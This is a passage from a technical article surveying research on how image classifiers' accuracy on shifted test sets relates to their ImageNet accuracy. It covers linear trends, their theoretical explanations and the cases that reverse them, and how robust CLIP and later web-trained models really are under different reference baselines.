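
$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta))=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta))+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cos(\theta,\Delta),$$

where $\cos(\theta,\Delta)$ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift.

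Without the last term, every linear classifier would lie exactly on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The last term is small if the classifier was chosen independently of $\Delta$, because two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is at most

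$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. With $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=\sigma=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, it is at most 0.136 in 100 dimensions and 0.004 in 100,000. For a classifier with 95% ID accuracy and a slope of 0.7, these limits correspond to about three points of OOD accuracy in 100 dimensions and less than a tenth of a point in 100,000.

With the same slope of 0.7, the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 87.5% for a model with 95% ID accuracy, because the probit of 95% is 1.645 and multiplying it by 0.7 gives 1.151, the probit of 87.5%. For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the probit of 0.842 becomes 0.589, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 72.2%.

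This would explain why model size, training algorithm and number of training examples made so little difference in the experiments. They affect which $\theta$ training produces, and therefore how far along the line the classifier is, but any procedure that uses only examples from $D$ produces a $\theta$ that is independent of $\Delta$.

Miller and colleagues also simulated the setting in 100,000 dimensions with $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$. Two kinds of linear classifier followed the predicted line, and so did nearest neighbours and random forests, which the theorem does not cover.

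Miller and colleagues did not offer the model as a description of real photographs, which do not form two round clouds. The model's line also always maps 50% accuracy to 50% accuracy, whereas their conjecture about real data needs an offset as well as a slope.

### What if the training data reveal the shift?

The theorem requires a classifier that is independent of $\Delta$. Miller and colleagues note that pretraining on data from another distribution may break this requirement, because the data may contain information about the shift. The weights can then point partly in the direction of $\Delta$, and the cosine term no longer vanishes.

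With $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=\sigma=1$ and a cosine of 0.5, the extra term is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, which raises the probit of the more accurate classifier from 1.151 to 1.401.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, cosine 0 | OOD accuracy, cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 79.9% |

A cosine of 0.5 is far larger than chance would produce, since the typical cosine between unrelated directions in 100,000 dimensions is about 0.003. So extra data can move a classifier off the line only if it differs from the original data in roughly the same direction as the test set does, no matter how much of it there is or where it comes from.

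In another simulation, Miller and colleagues added 0, 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. The extra examples raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. For each number of extra examples, the classifiers fell roughly on a separate line, although the theorem no longer guarantees one. CLIP's web images might work like these extra examples, but the theorem can't settle whether they contain the relevant information, so that has to be tested empirically.

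The cosine can also be negative. Someone who knows a classifier's weights can choose a shift that points against them, which is a simple model of an adversarial attack. ImageNet-A may be a milder case, since it includes only pictures that one network misclassified, so the shift was not independent of the models.

### A prediction about noise

The Gaussian model also gives a reason why plain random noise might break the trend. In the version above, the original noise is equally strong in every direction. Suppose instead that it has a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how strongly the data vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Adding independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every coordinate then divides a classifier's probit accuracy by

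$$\sqrt{1+\frac{s^2\,\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}}.$$

This number is the same for all classifiers only if $\Sigma$ has equal strength in every direction.

In an invented example, two classifiers both have 95% ID accuracy, but one uses a direction in which the data have a variance of 1 and the other uses a direction with a variance of 0.01. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 in each direction divides the first classifier's probit by 1.12 and the second's by 5.1, so their accuracies fall to 93% and 63%. If the noise had the same covariance as the data, up to a scaling factor, both probits would shrink by the same factor and the linear trend would remain.

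Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same collection of models and two kinds of noise of similar strength. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel value, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images.

This is good evidence, because the team used the theory to create a shift that nobody had tested, and the result matched the prediction. But it concerns only one property of one synthetic shift. The theory does not predict which natural shifts will produce a line, and Miller and colleagues say they would want a full theory to explain why fog produces one and plain noise does not.

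### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, base their explanation on the models rather than the shift. Earlier work had found that image classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same pictures. On ImageNet, the probability that two models are both right or both wrong was about 0.25 higher than if their errors were independent.

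Mania and Sra use a related quantity, the dominance probability, which is the probability that the less accurate of two models gets a picture right and the more accurate one gets it wrong. If errors were independent, models with accuracies of 70% and 80% would have a dominance probability of $0.7\times0.2=14\%$. Among 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested, no pair reached 9%, and 76% of the pairs were below 5%. So a more accurate model gets most of the pictures right that a less accurate one does, along with others.

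To see how this leads to a line, take three models with ImageNet accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and suppose that each gets everything right that the weaker ones do. The pictures then fall into four groups:

| Which models are right | Share of ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|
| all three | 60% |
| the two better ones | 10% |
| only the best | 10% |
| none | 20% |

The size of each middle group equals the accuracy gap between two neighbouring models. If a shift changes both groups by about the same factor, the gaps stay in proportion and the three models remain on a line. If the shift instead enlarges one group to 40% and removes the other, the accuracies can become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two.

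The explanation therefore requires both similar errors and a shift that leaves the probabilities of such groups roughly in proportion. Mania and Sra checked the second condition for all triples of the 66 models. For every group in which some but not all of the three models are right, the probability on ImageNetV2 was at most 1.38 times the ImageNet probability plus 0.8 percentage points, and at least 0.69 times the ImageNet probability minus 0.5 points.

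A mild shift isn't enough by itself either. For three models that make errors independently, Mania and Sra constructed a shift within these limits that changed accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model fell below the one that had been weakest.

Both conditions can be measured, so this account is closer to real data than the Gaussian model, but it guarantees a looser fit than the real models show. For three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and dominance probabilities of up to 5%, it guarantees only that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three. The real models were within about one point of a single line on the probit scale. The theory also gives no reason to prefer the probit scale, since two straight segments on ordinary axes fit almost as well.

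Mania and Sra also don't explain why the models are so similar, though they ask whether the cause is the training data, the kinds of model or something else. They guess that CLIP might escape the trend because its errors differ from those of earlier models, but they do not test this.

Different models may fall on one line partly because of the test pictures. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) gave each picture a confusion score, which is high when a group of networks trained on CIFAR-10 spread their predictions over many classes. The average score was 0.36 on the CIFAR-10 test set, about 0.54 on two rebuilt test sets and 0.64 on CINIC-10. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the larger share of confusing pictures. If a shift mainly changes the mix of easy and hard pictures, and the same pictures are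 hard for most models, the models' accuracies should fall together.

Şimşek and colleagues also mention a finding that conflicts with low dominance probabilities. Very large networks can do worse than smaller ones on minority groups within a dataset, because they memorise the few examples instead of learning from them. The more accurate model then misclassifies images that a weaker model got right.

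### When better models do worse

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere, such as the link between a sea background and the label "sea turtle". If the test set reverses the link, so that most sea turtles appear on land, relying on the background raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. In the Gaussian model, this corresponds to a shift against something that training on the original data encourages, rather than a shift in a random direction.

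Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in practice. Their main example is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found no line. They took ten networks trained identically except for the random seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. A method that forces classifiers to use different features produced a wider range of models and made the downward trend much clearer.

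Teney and colleagues then put all ten networks in one plot and kept only the versions with ten passes. The downward trends disappeared, leaving a near-vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. They conclude that earlier studies missed reversals by comparing too narrow a selection of models. They also found reversals on four of five further datasets. One of these contains scientific paper abstracts from different periods. Another, Waterbirds, is an artificial set of bird pictures in which the link between bird and background flips between training and testing.

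The trend can also curve without reversing everywhere. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied subpopulation shifts, in which the same groups appear in training and testing but in different proportions. In a typical set-up, 90% of the training examples came from a majority group and 10% from a minority, while the test set had equal shares. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets. When they plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the points followed a curve they call a "moon shape".

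One model can have higher ID accuracy than another but lower OOD accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that majority examples make up 90% of the ID test set and 50% of the OOD test set. A model that gets 85% of the majority and 70% of the minority right then scores 83.5% ID and 77.5% OOD, while a model that gets 95% and 30% right scores 88.5% ID and 62.5% OOD. In controlled experiments, Liang and colleagues found that stronger spurious correlations in the training data made the relation between ID and OOD accuracy more curved. They present this as an addition to the earlier work rather than a contradiction, since the models still followed a precise pattern.

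Spurious correlations alone do not always reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. They also randomly corrupted labels with probability 0.5.

| Labels | Do the models fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| clean | yes | positive |
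| noisy | no, for example because training stopped early | positive but weaker |
| noisy | yes | negative |

The proposed mechanism is memorisation. A wrongly labelled picture has no relevant features that support its label, so a model can fit it only by giving weight to irrelevant ones. Those weights may do little harm on familiar data, but they cause errors that add up when a shift changes the irrelevant features.

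Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose that the classifier uses $k$ irrelevant features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and that the shift pushes against those weights with an average strength of $\gamma$ (a different quantity from the $\gamma$ above) and a random spread of $\sigma$. If no example in the positive class has a score above $C$, with $C\le\tau\gamma k$, the probability that the shift flips the answer for such an example is at least

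$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

With $\tau=M=\sigma=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=10$, this is 34% with 30 irrelevant features and over 99.9% with 100. In a simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

The theorem assumes that the shift pushes against the learned weights, whereas Miller and colleagues assume that it is unrelated to them. The two results are compatible because they describe different shifts, but it is hard to know which description fits a given dataset.

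### Does a line mean that a test is too easy?

Many researchers use shifted test sets to test whether models rely on spurious correlations. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test set on which accuracy follows a rising line is unsuitable for that purpose. The paper derives conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it examined still showed a line.

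Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example. In one collection of chest X-rays, images of collapsed lungs often included a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube could miss patients who had not yet been treated. If the test images come from other hospitals but tubes still appear with collapsed lungs, the model will score well, so the test will not reveal the problem.

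A rising line can also hide failures on images that are in the test set. Suppose a better model gains 30 points over a weaker one on 70% of the images and loses 10 points on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 18 points higher, so the loss isn't visible in the total.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method to find such groups (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). They recorded which of up to 4,200 models classified each shifted example correctly, then searched for a subset of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. They used some models to choose the subset and others to check the result. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

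| Shifted data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from one unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife cameras at another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
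| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the subset. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, which suggests that the chosen subsets are not just collections of hard pictures. The result also held, though more weakly, when the models used to check the subsets had different designs from those used to choose them.

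These percentages are easy to over-read because a correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size. If a better model loses two points on 77% of the X-rays, a gain of seven points on the others still puts it ahead overall. The method also deliberately searches for reversals, and it checks them on new models but not on new pictures. It found little on the sketches.

The reversed trends found among conventionally trained models did not appear in models that match pictures with text. When Salaudeen and colleagues applied such models zero-shot, the correlations on the selected subsets were between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because these models had not trained on the original data either, or may have seen both sets during pretraining.

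### Do these findings undermine the ImageNet trend?

The reversals above limit the scope of the linear trend more than they undermine it. They come from medical images, text, satellite images with corrupted labels and other datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues did not search ImageNet's shifted test sets for hidden subsets, so the measured line between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 still holds.

The criticism that earlier studies compared too few kinds of model is stronger, because the ImageNet collections consist largely of finished networks tuned for high ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues had already partly addressed this for CIFAR-10 by testing networks after every pass through the training data, and these stayed on the line. A harder test would use methods that deliberately produce unusual models.

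The later work rules out a common reading of the line, that ImageNet classifiers do not depend on spurious cues. ImageNetV2 is weak evidence for that reading because its pictures come from Flickr, as many of the original ones do, and presumably show objects in the same settings, such as sea turtles in the sea. ObjectNet is better evidence because its backgrounds are random, and accuracy there still rose with ImageNet accuracy. This suggests that better ImageNet models did not improve mainly by relying more on backgrounds, but it leaves other cues untested.

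Effective robustness has the same limit because it is also computed from averages. A model far above the baseline may still do worse than an ordinary classifier on some groups of the shifted images.

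## How far did CLIP depart from the line?

Zero-shot CLIP was well above the baseline on both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. No technique before 2021 had lifted a classifier far above it on either. Radford and colleagues trained eight main versions of CLIP, five of them ResNets and three vision transformers, a newer design that splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another. The largest needed nearly a hundred times as much computation as the smallest. All of the zero-shot models had much higher effective robustness than ImageNet classifiers, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run or network design.

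There was reason to expect something like this, because a model that has never trained on ImageNet can't have learned patterns that hold only in ImageNet's pictures. But Radford and colleagues cautioned that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading patterns that its web images share with the test pictures.

The departure is easiest to see on ImageNetV2, which has all 1,000 classes. The best CLIP model, a vision transformer, scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, a drop of about 6 points. Fang and colleagues note that most ImageNet models lose about 12. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted gives 64.4% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 76.2% on ImageNet, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 5.7 points. The conjecture by Miller and colleagues allows models trained on ImageNet a margin of one point.

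CLIP's small drop also bears on the dispute over whether ImageNetV2 is harder by accident. Engstrom and colleagues attributed about eight points of the usual twelve-point drop to pictures that are harder to recognise. CLIP lost only six points in total. Either the harder pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy less than that of ImageNet models, or the estimate of eight points is too high.

### The average over seven shifts

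Radford and colleagues summarised their results as the gap between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on seven natural shifts. For each shifted set, they computed ImageNet accuracy on the matching classes only. For the two video sets, they averaged the scores on single frames and on the worst nearby frame. They found that zero-shot CLIP models cut the gap by up to 75%.

The main point of comparison was a ResNet-101, a deeper version of the ResNet-50, with the same ImageNet accuracy as the best CLIP model. It made five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. This ratio is possible because most of the shifted sets cover fewer classes, which makes the matching ImageNet test easier. Over all 1,000 classes, a model with 76.2% accuracy gets 23.8% of the pictures wrong, and five times that would be more than 100%.

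Suppose an ordinary model gets 90% of the matching ImageNet pictures right and 50% of the shifted ones, a gap of 40 points. Cutting that gap by 75% without changing the ImageNet accuracy would leave a gap of 10 points, so the model would get 80% of the shifted pictures right. The best CLIP model's actual average over the seven sets, calculated from its published scores, is 79.0%.

Comparing models with equal ImageNet accuracy favours a model whose ImageNet accuracy is low relative to its general ability. A harder test compares CLIP with the strongest classifiers of the time, whatever their ImageNet scores. Two of these, like CLIP, used far more data than ImageNet contains. Google's Noisy Student learned partly from a very large set of extra images labelled by an earlier model, and a ResNeXt network learned to predict hashtags on Instagram photos before training on ImageNet.

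| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Noisy Student | Instagram ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 80.2% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 84.9% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 68.5% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 47.6% | 59.1% |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single / worst frame | 95.3% / 89.2% | 88.0% / 82.1% | 85.8% / 72.2% |
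| YTBB-Robust, single / worst frame | 95.2% / 88.5% | 67.7% / 63.5% | 68.9% / 57.7% |
| Average of the seven shifts | 79.0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |

CLIP scored highest on five of the seven shifts, although Noisy Student was 12 points ahead on ImageNet. So unlike the hypothetical model C, CLIP did not rise above the baseline only by getting worse at everything. Noisy Student still led by 10 points on ImageNetV2, whose pictures most resemble ImageNet's.

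Earlier models shared some of CLIP's strength on drawings and other renditions. Radford and colleagues suspected that CLIP did well on ImageNet-R because its web images included a lot of creative content, and they pointed to similar behaviour in the Instagram models. On ImageNet-Sketch, the Instagram model scored only 1.1 points below CLIP, though the Instagram model was 10 points better on ImageNet.

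### How much came from choosing the class names?

The classes in some of the shifted sets do not match ImageNet's. On YTBB-Robust, an ImageNet model can recognise a person only through narrower classes such as scuba diver, but a zero-shot model can use the word "person". Radford and colleagues tested CLIP both with ImageNet's class names throughout and with names written for each test set. The second method raised average effective robustness by 5 points.

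Nearly all of that gain came from the video sets. ObjectNet gained 2.3 points, even though its classes were meant to correspond to ImageNet's. The published scores suggest a rough gain of 26 points on YTBB-Robust. Zero-shot CLIP averaged about 92% there with class names written for the test set. A linear probe on CLIP's features, which has ImageNet's 1,000 outputs, averaged about 66%, and its video scores hardly differed from those of zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet's class names.

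CLIP's scores in the table include this advantage. Without it, CLIP's average would be about 74%, against 72.4% for Noisy Student, so most of the lead in the bottom row comes from better class names. These names help anyone who uses the model, but the gain from them isn't evidence that CLIP recognises unfamiliar pictures better. The results on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A aren't affected, because those sets use ImageNet's own classes.

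The video scores also provide no evidence that CLIP was steadier than Noisy Student from one frame to the next. Counting the worst nearby frame instead of a single one lowered CLIP's score by 6.1 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 6.7 on YTBB-Robust, and Noisy Student's by 5.9 and 4.2.

### Did other models repeat the result?

Several Google models soon departed from the line too. ALIGN and BASIC learned to match web images with text, as CLIP did, and Fang and colleagues group them with CLIP as models of unprecedented robustness. LiT starts with an already trained image network and trains only a text network to match it. In scores collected by Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Perception Encoder*, BASIC lost 5.1 points on ImageNetV2 and a large version of LiT lost 5.0, so the small drop was not peculiar to OpenAI's data or code. The Google models are a less clean test, though, because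 some of them used JFT-3B, an internal image collection that Bolya and colleagues describe as "likely tuned for ImageNet".

The best models now score far higher than CLIP. Meta trained its Perception Encoder (PE) models on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. SigLIP 2 is Google's counterpart. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for the largest version of each and for some earlier models.

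| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% | 77.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% |
| BASIC | 85.7% | 80.6% | 82.3% | 85.6% | 95.7% | 76.1% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 77.6% |
| LiT, 22 billion parameters | 85.9% | 80.9% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 96.0% | – |
| EVA, 18 billion parameters | 83.9% | 78.2% | 83.6% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 74.3% |
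| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| PE (2025) | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 76.5% |

PE misclassifies about a third as many ImageNet-A pictures as CLIP did. Larger networks explain only part of the improvement. The smallest PE model scores 62.4% on ImageNet-A and 66.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. A CLIP model of about the same size scores 47.8% and 46.1%, according to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026).

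Much of this progress is a general gain in accuracy that also shows on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, the distance from the old trend has hardly changed. The line from Recht and colleagues, extended slightly beyond their best model, gives 74.6% for a model with PE's ImageNet accuracy. PE is 5.6 points above the line, compared with 5.7 for CLIP in 2021.

Bolya and colleagues use "robustness" to mean a plain average over six test sets, one of which is ImageNet itself. PE scores 86.6% on this measure and CLIP scores 74.2%, but a more accurate model would score higher even if it stayed on the same trend line. Some steps in PE's training did raise accuracy on shifted test sets more than on ImageNet. The video stage, for example, added 0.2 points on ImageNet, 1.1 on ObjectNet and 1.4 on ImageNet-A.

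The gain from web training also varies from shift to shift. The small version of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, and the best CLIP model both score 76.2% on ImageNet. SigLIP scores 7.7 points higher than CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch but 32.1 points lower on ImageNet-A. The two models differ in size, image resolution and training data, so this comparison can't isolate a cause. But it shows that ImageNet accuracy alone doesn't predict a model's accuracy on these sets once web-trained models are included.

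High scores no longer require captions in pretraining either. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for linear probes on features learned from images alone. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, DINOv3's scores were comparable to those of the best caption-trained models. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it was ahead of SigLIP 2 and close behind PE. Its predecessor, DINOv2, had scored 13 points lower on ObjectNet and 10 points lower on ImageNet-R. These results are not directly comparable with the zero-shot scores in the table, because a linear probe learns from labelled ImageNet pictures.

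PE was still at or near the top in comparisons from 2026. In *TIPSv2* (2026), which introduces a newer general-purpose encoder, PE and SigLIP 2 had the highest zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, at 85.4% and 85.0%, while the new model reached 80.7%. Bensaid and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the features of several encoders, using the class names and 16 labelled ImageNet images per class. The middle-sized PE model did best on the shifted test sets, with 78.2% on ImageNetV2, 71.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, 88.1% on ImageNet-A and 93.9% on ImageNet-R. Adding DINOv3's features to PE's lowered all four scores slightly.

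### A different reference reverses the verdict

All these measurements of effective robustness hold ImageNet accuracy fixed. That is accuracy on familiar data for a model trained on ImageNet, but for CLIP the ImageNet test is itself something of a distribution shift. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this difference makes the comparison unfair.

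The researchers tested the argument with models whose training data they knew. Some were trained on ImageNet, either as standard classifiers or by the CLIP method with captions such as "A photo of a tortoise". Others were trained by the CLIP method on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. To get a wide range of accuracies, the researchers also trained models on random subsets containing 5% to 50% of the data.

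YFCC has captions but no class labels, so the team made a labelled test set. It searched each picture's tags for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the picture only if exactly one class matched. It then set aside 50 pictures for each class that had at least 100. This gave 22,550 test pictures in 451 classes, and the models saw none of these pictures in training. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so some are presumably wrong.

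When the team plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models lay above the line for the ImageNet models except at very low accuracies, so the YFCC models were more robust by the usual measure. When it plotted the same ImageNetV2 scores against accuracy on the YFCC test set instead of ImageNet, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models.

Two invented models show how this can happen:

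| Invented model | ImageNet | YFCC test set | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, trained on ImageNet | 62% | 45% | 50% |
| Q, trained on YFCC | 56% | 52% | 50% |

Models P and Q both get half of the ImageNetV2 pictures right, but Q scores lower on ImageNet and P scores lower on YFCC. A lower reference score lowers the accuracy that the baseline predicts, so Q looks more robust when ImageNet is the reference and P looks more robust when YFCC is. In each case, the model that looks more robust is the one whose training data doesn't match the reference test.

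### Holding two accuracies fixed

Shi and colleagues propose using both references at once. Let $x$ be a model's accuracy on the first reference test and $y$ its accuracy on the second. The new baseline is

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b,$$

where a least-squares fit to many models determines the weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the offset $b$. Effective robustness is again a model's real accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy that the baseline predicts, which is now $\beta(x,y)$.

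With two references, the baseline on the logit scale is a plane rather than a line, and a model is more robust than expected if it lies above the plane. In this example, $w_x=0.6$, $w_y=0.5$ and $b=-0.19$. P's reference accuracies of 62% and 45% have logits of 0.490 and −0.201, so its predicted logit is $0.294-0.100-0.19=0.004$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50.1%. The same calculation for Q gives 49.9%. Both models actually score 50%, so they have almost no effective robustness and the contradiction disappears.

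The first test of the method used small images. Miller and colleagues had found that models trained on ImageNet lay above the CIFAR-10 trend line. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. With CIFAR-10 accuracy as the only reference, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points on CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set. Adding ImageNet accuracy as a second reference reduced the average to 0.56 points. On CINIC-10, which uses images from ImageNet, the average fell from 2.77 to −0.52 points.

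The team then compared ImageNet models with web-trained ones on four of the usual shifted sets, leaving out ImageNet-A because its trend is not a straight line. Besides YFCC, the team used a random sample of 15 million pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. The table gives the average effective robustness of the web-trained models, in points.

| Shifted set | YFCC models, one reference | YFCC models, two references | LAION models, one reference | LAION models, two references |
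|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.69 | −0.16 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.44 | 1.07 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.90 | 0.89 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 3.32 | 1.27 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 2.59 | 0.77 | 5.96 | 0.00 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with earlier ones, because Shi and colleagues fitted their baselines to all the models together, while Taori and colleagues fitted theirs only to standard ImageNet models. A joint line runs between the ImageNet models and the others, so the ImageNet models score below zero. In the LAION comparison with one reference, they averaged −5.05 points, 11 points below the others. With two references, the difference almost vanished.

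The joint fit also makes some of the small averages unsurprising. A least-squares fit passes through the middle of the models it uses, so their distances from it roughly cancel. Each group's average need not be near zero, but because of this cancelling, the quality of the fit is better evidence than the averages. An extra variable always improves a fit a little, but the improvement from a line to a plane was unusually large here. On ImageNet-R, in the LAION comparison, one line accounted for 22% of the variation in rescaled accuracy among 107 models, while the plane accounted for 98%, and the typical error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-Sketch, the share of variation accounted for rose from 28% to 94%.

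On ImageNetV2, a single line already explained 99% of the variation, and a plane fit only slightly better. The choice of reference matters most for drawings and other renditions, where web-trained models had their largest lead.

### Does the plane predict other models?

Models that were not used in the fit provide a stronger test. Shi and colleagues downloaded several that other teams had trained and measured their distance from the baselines. One came from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and had been trained on all of LAION-400M, a dataset about as large as CLIP's own. They also tested SLIP, which combines CLIP training with a second task, learning to match altered copies of the same picture.

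| Downloaded models | Training data | Average, one reference | Average, two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION-400M | 22.59 | 1.30 |
| CLIP, trained by the SLIP team | YFCC | 5.35 | −1.34 |
| SLIP | YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 |

The LAION-400M result is the most relevant to OpenAI's CLIP. A plane fitted to models trained on at most 15 million web pairs predicted the accuracy of a model trained on about 27 times as many, with an average error of 2.6 points. Measured against the plane's prediction, the model's apparent advantage of 38.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch became a deficit of 1.3 points. Its advantage on ImageNet-R shrank from 39.8 points to a still noticeable 7.5.

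However, the figures of nearly 40 points exaggerate the contrast. They are distances from joint lines that fitted poorly because each line runs between two separate groups of models, so a model can lie far from the line without being exceptional for its kind. The 7.5 points on ImageNet-R are also hard to interpret, since the model had far more training data than the models used to fit the plane, which may not hold for that much data.

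SLIP kept an advantage of 3.2 points on average and 5.0 points on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because SLIP's second task trains on altered images, so the YFCC test set may no longer represent its training data.

### What the objection removes and what it leaves

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. If effective robustness means accuracy beyond what both references predict, their results largely support that conclusion for the models they tested. The results also count against the idea that training on captions makes a model unusually accurate on any unfamiliar picture. A model trained on LAION does well on images like LAION's, and that ability, together with its ImageNet score, accounts for most of its success on the shifted sets.

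None of this changes the shifted scores. Among models that score 76.2% on ImageNet, those trained on ImageNet get about 64% on ImageNetV2, while CLIP gets 70.1%. CLIP is therefore a better choice for classifying the ImageNetV2 pictures than an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score. The old rule that an ImageNet score nearly determines a model's accuracy on other photographs still fails, and the plane replaces it with a rule that needs two scores.

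The second reference may also remove too much. If LAION contains many drawings, learning from them could make a model better at both LAION's test pictures and ImageNet-Sketch. Holding LAION accuracy fixed would then subtract part of the benefit that researchers want to measure. The results fit this explanation, since the second reference made by far the largest difference on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are close to each other compared with the shifted sets, and they acknowledge that the shifted sets may be less of a shift for web-trained models than for standard classifiers.

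Calling one model "more robust" than another therefore has no definite meaning when their training data differ, unless we state which accuracy the comparison is relative to. CLIP was much more robust than earlier classifiers relative to ImageNet accuracy, but the comparable models that Shi and colleagues tested were mostly about as robust as ordinary classifiers relative to accuracy on ImageNet and the web data together.

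The choice of reference can even change the order of models trained on the same data. When the LAION models were ranked by effective robustness on ImageNetV2, using only LAION accuracy as the reference tended to reverse the order found using both ImageNet and LAION accuracy (rank correlation −0.49). Shi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting their measure alongside the older one, and do not intend to replace the older one when all models share one training set.

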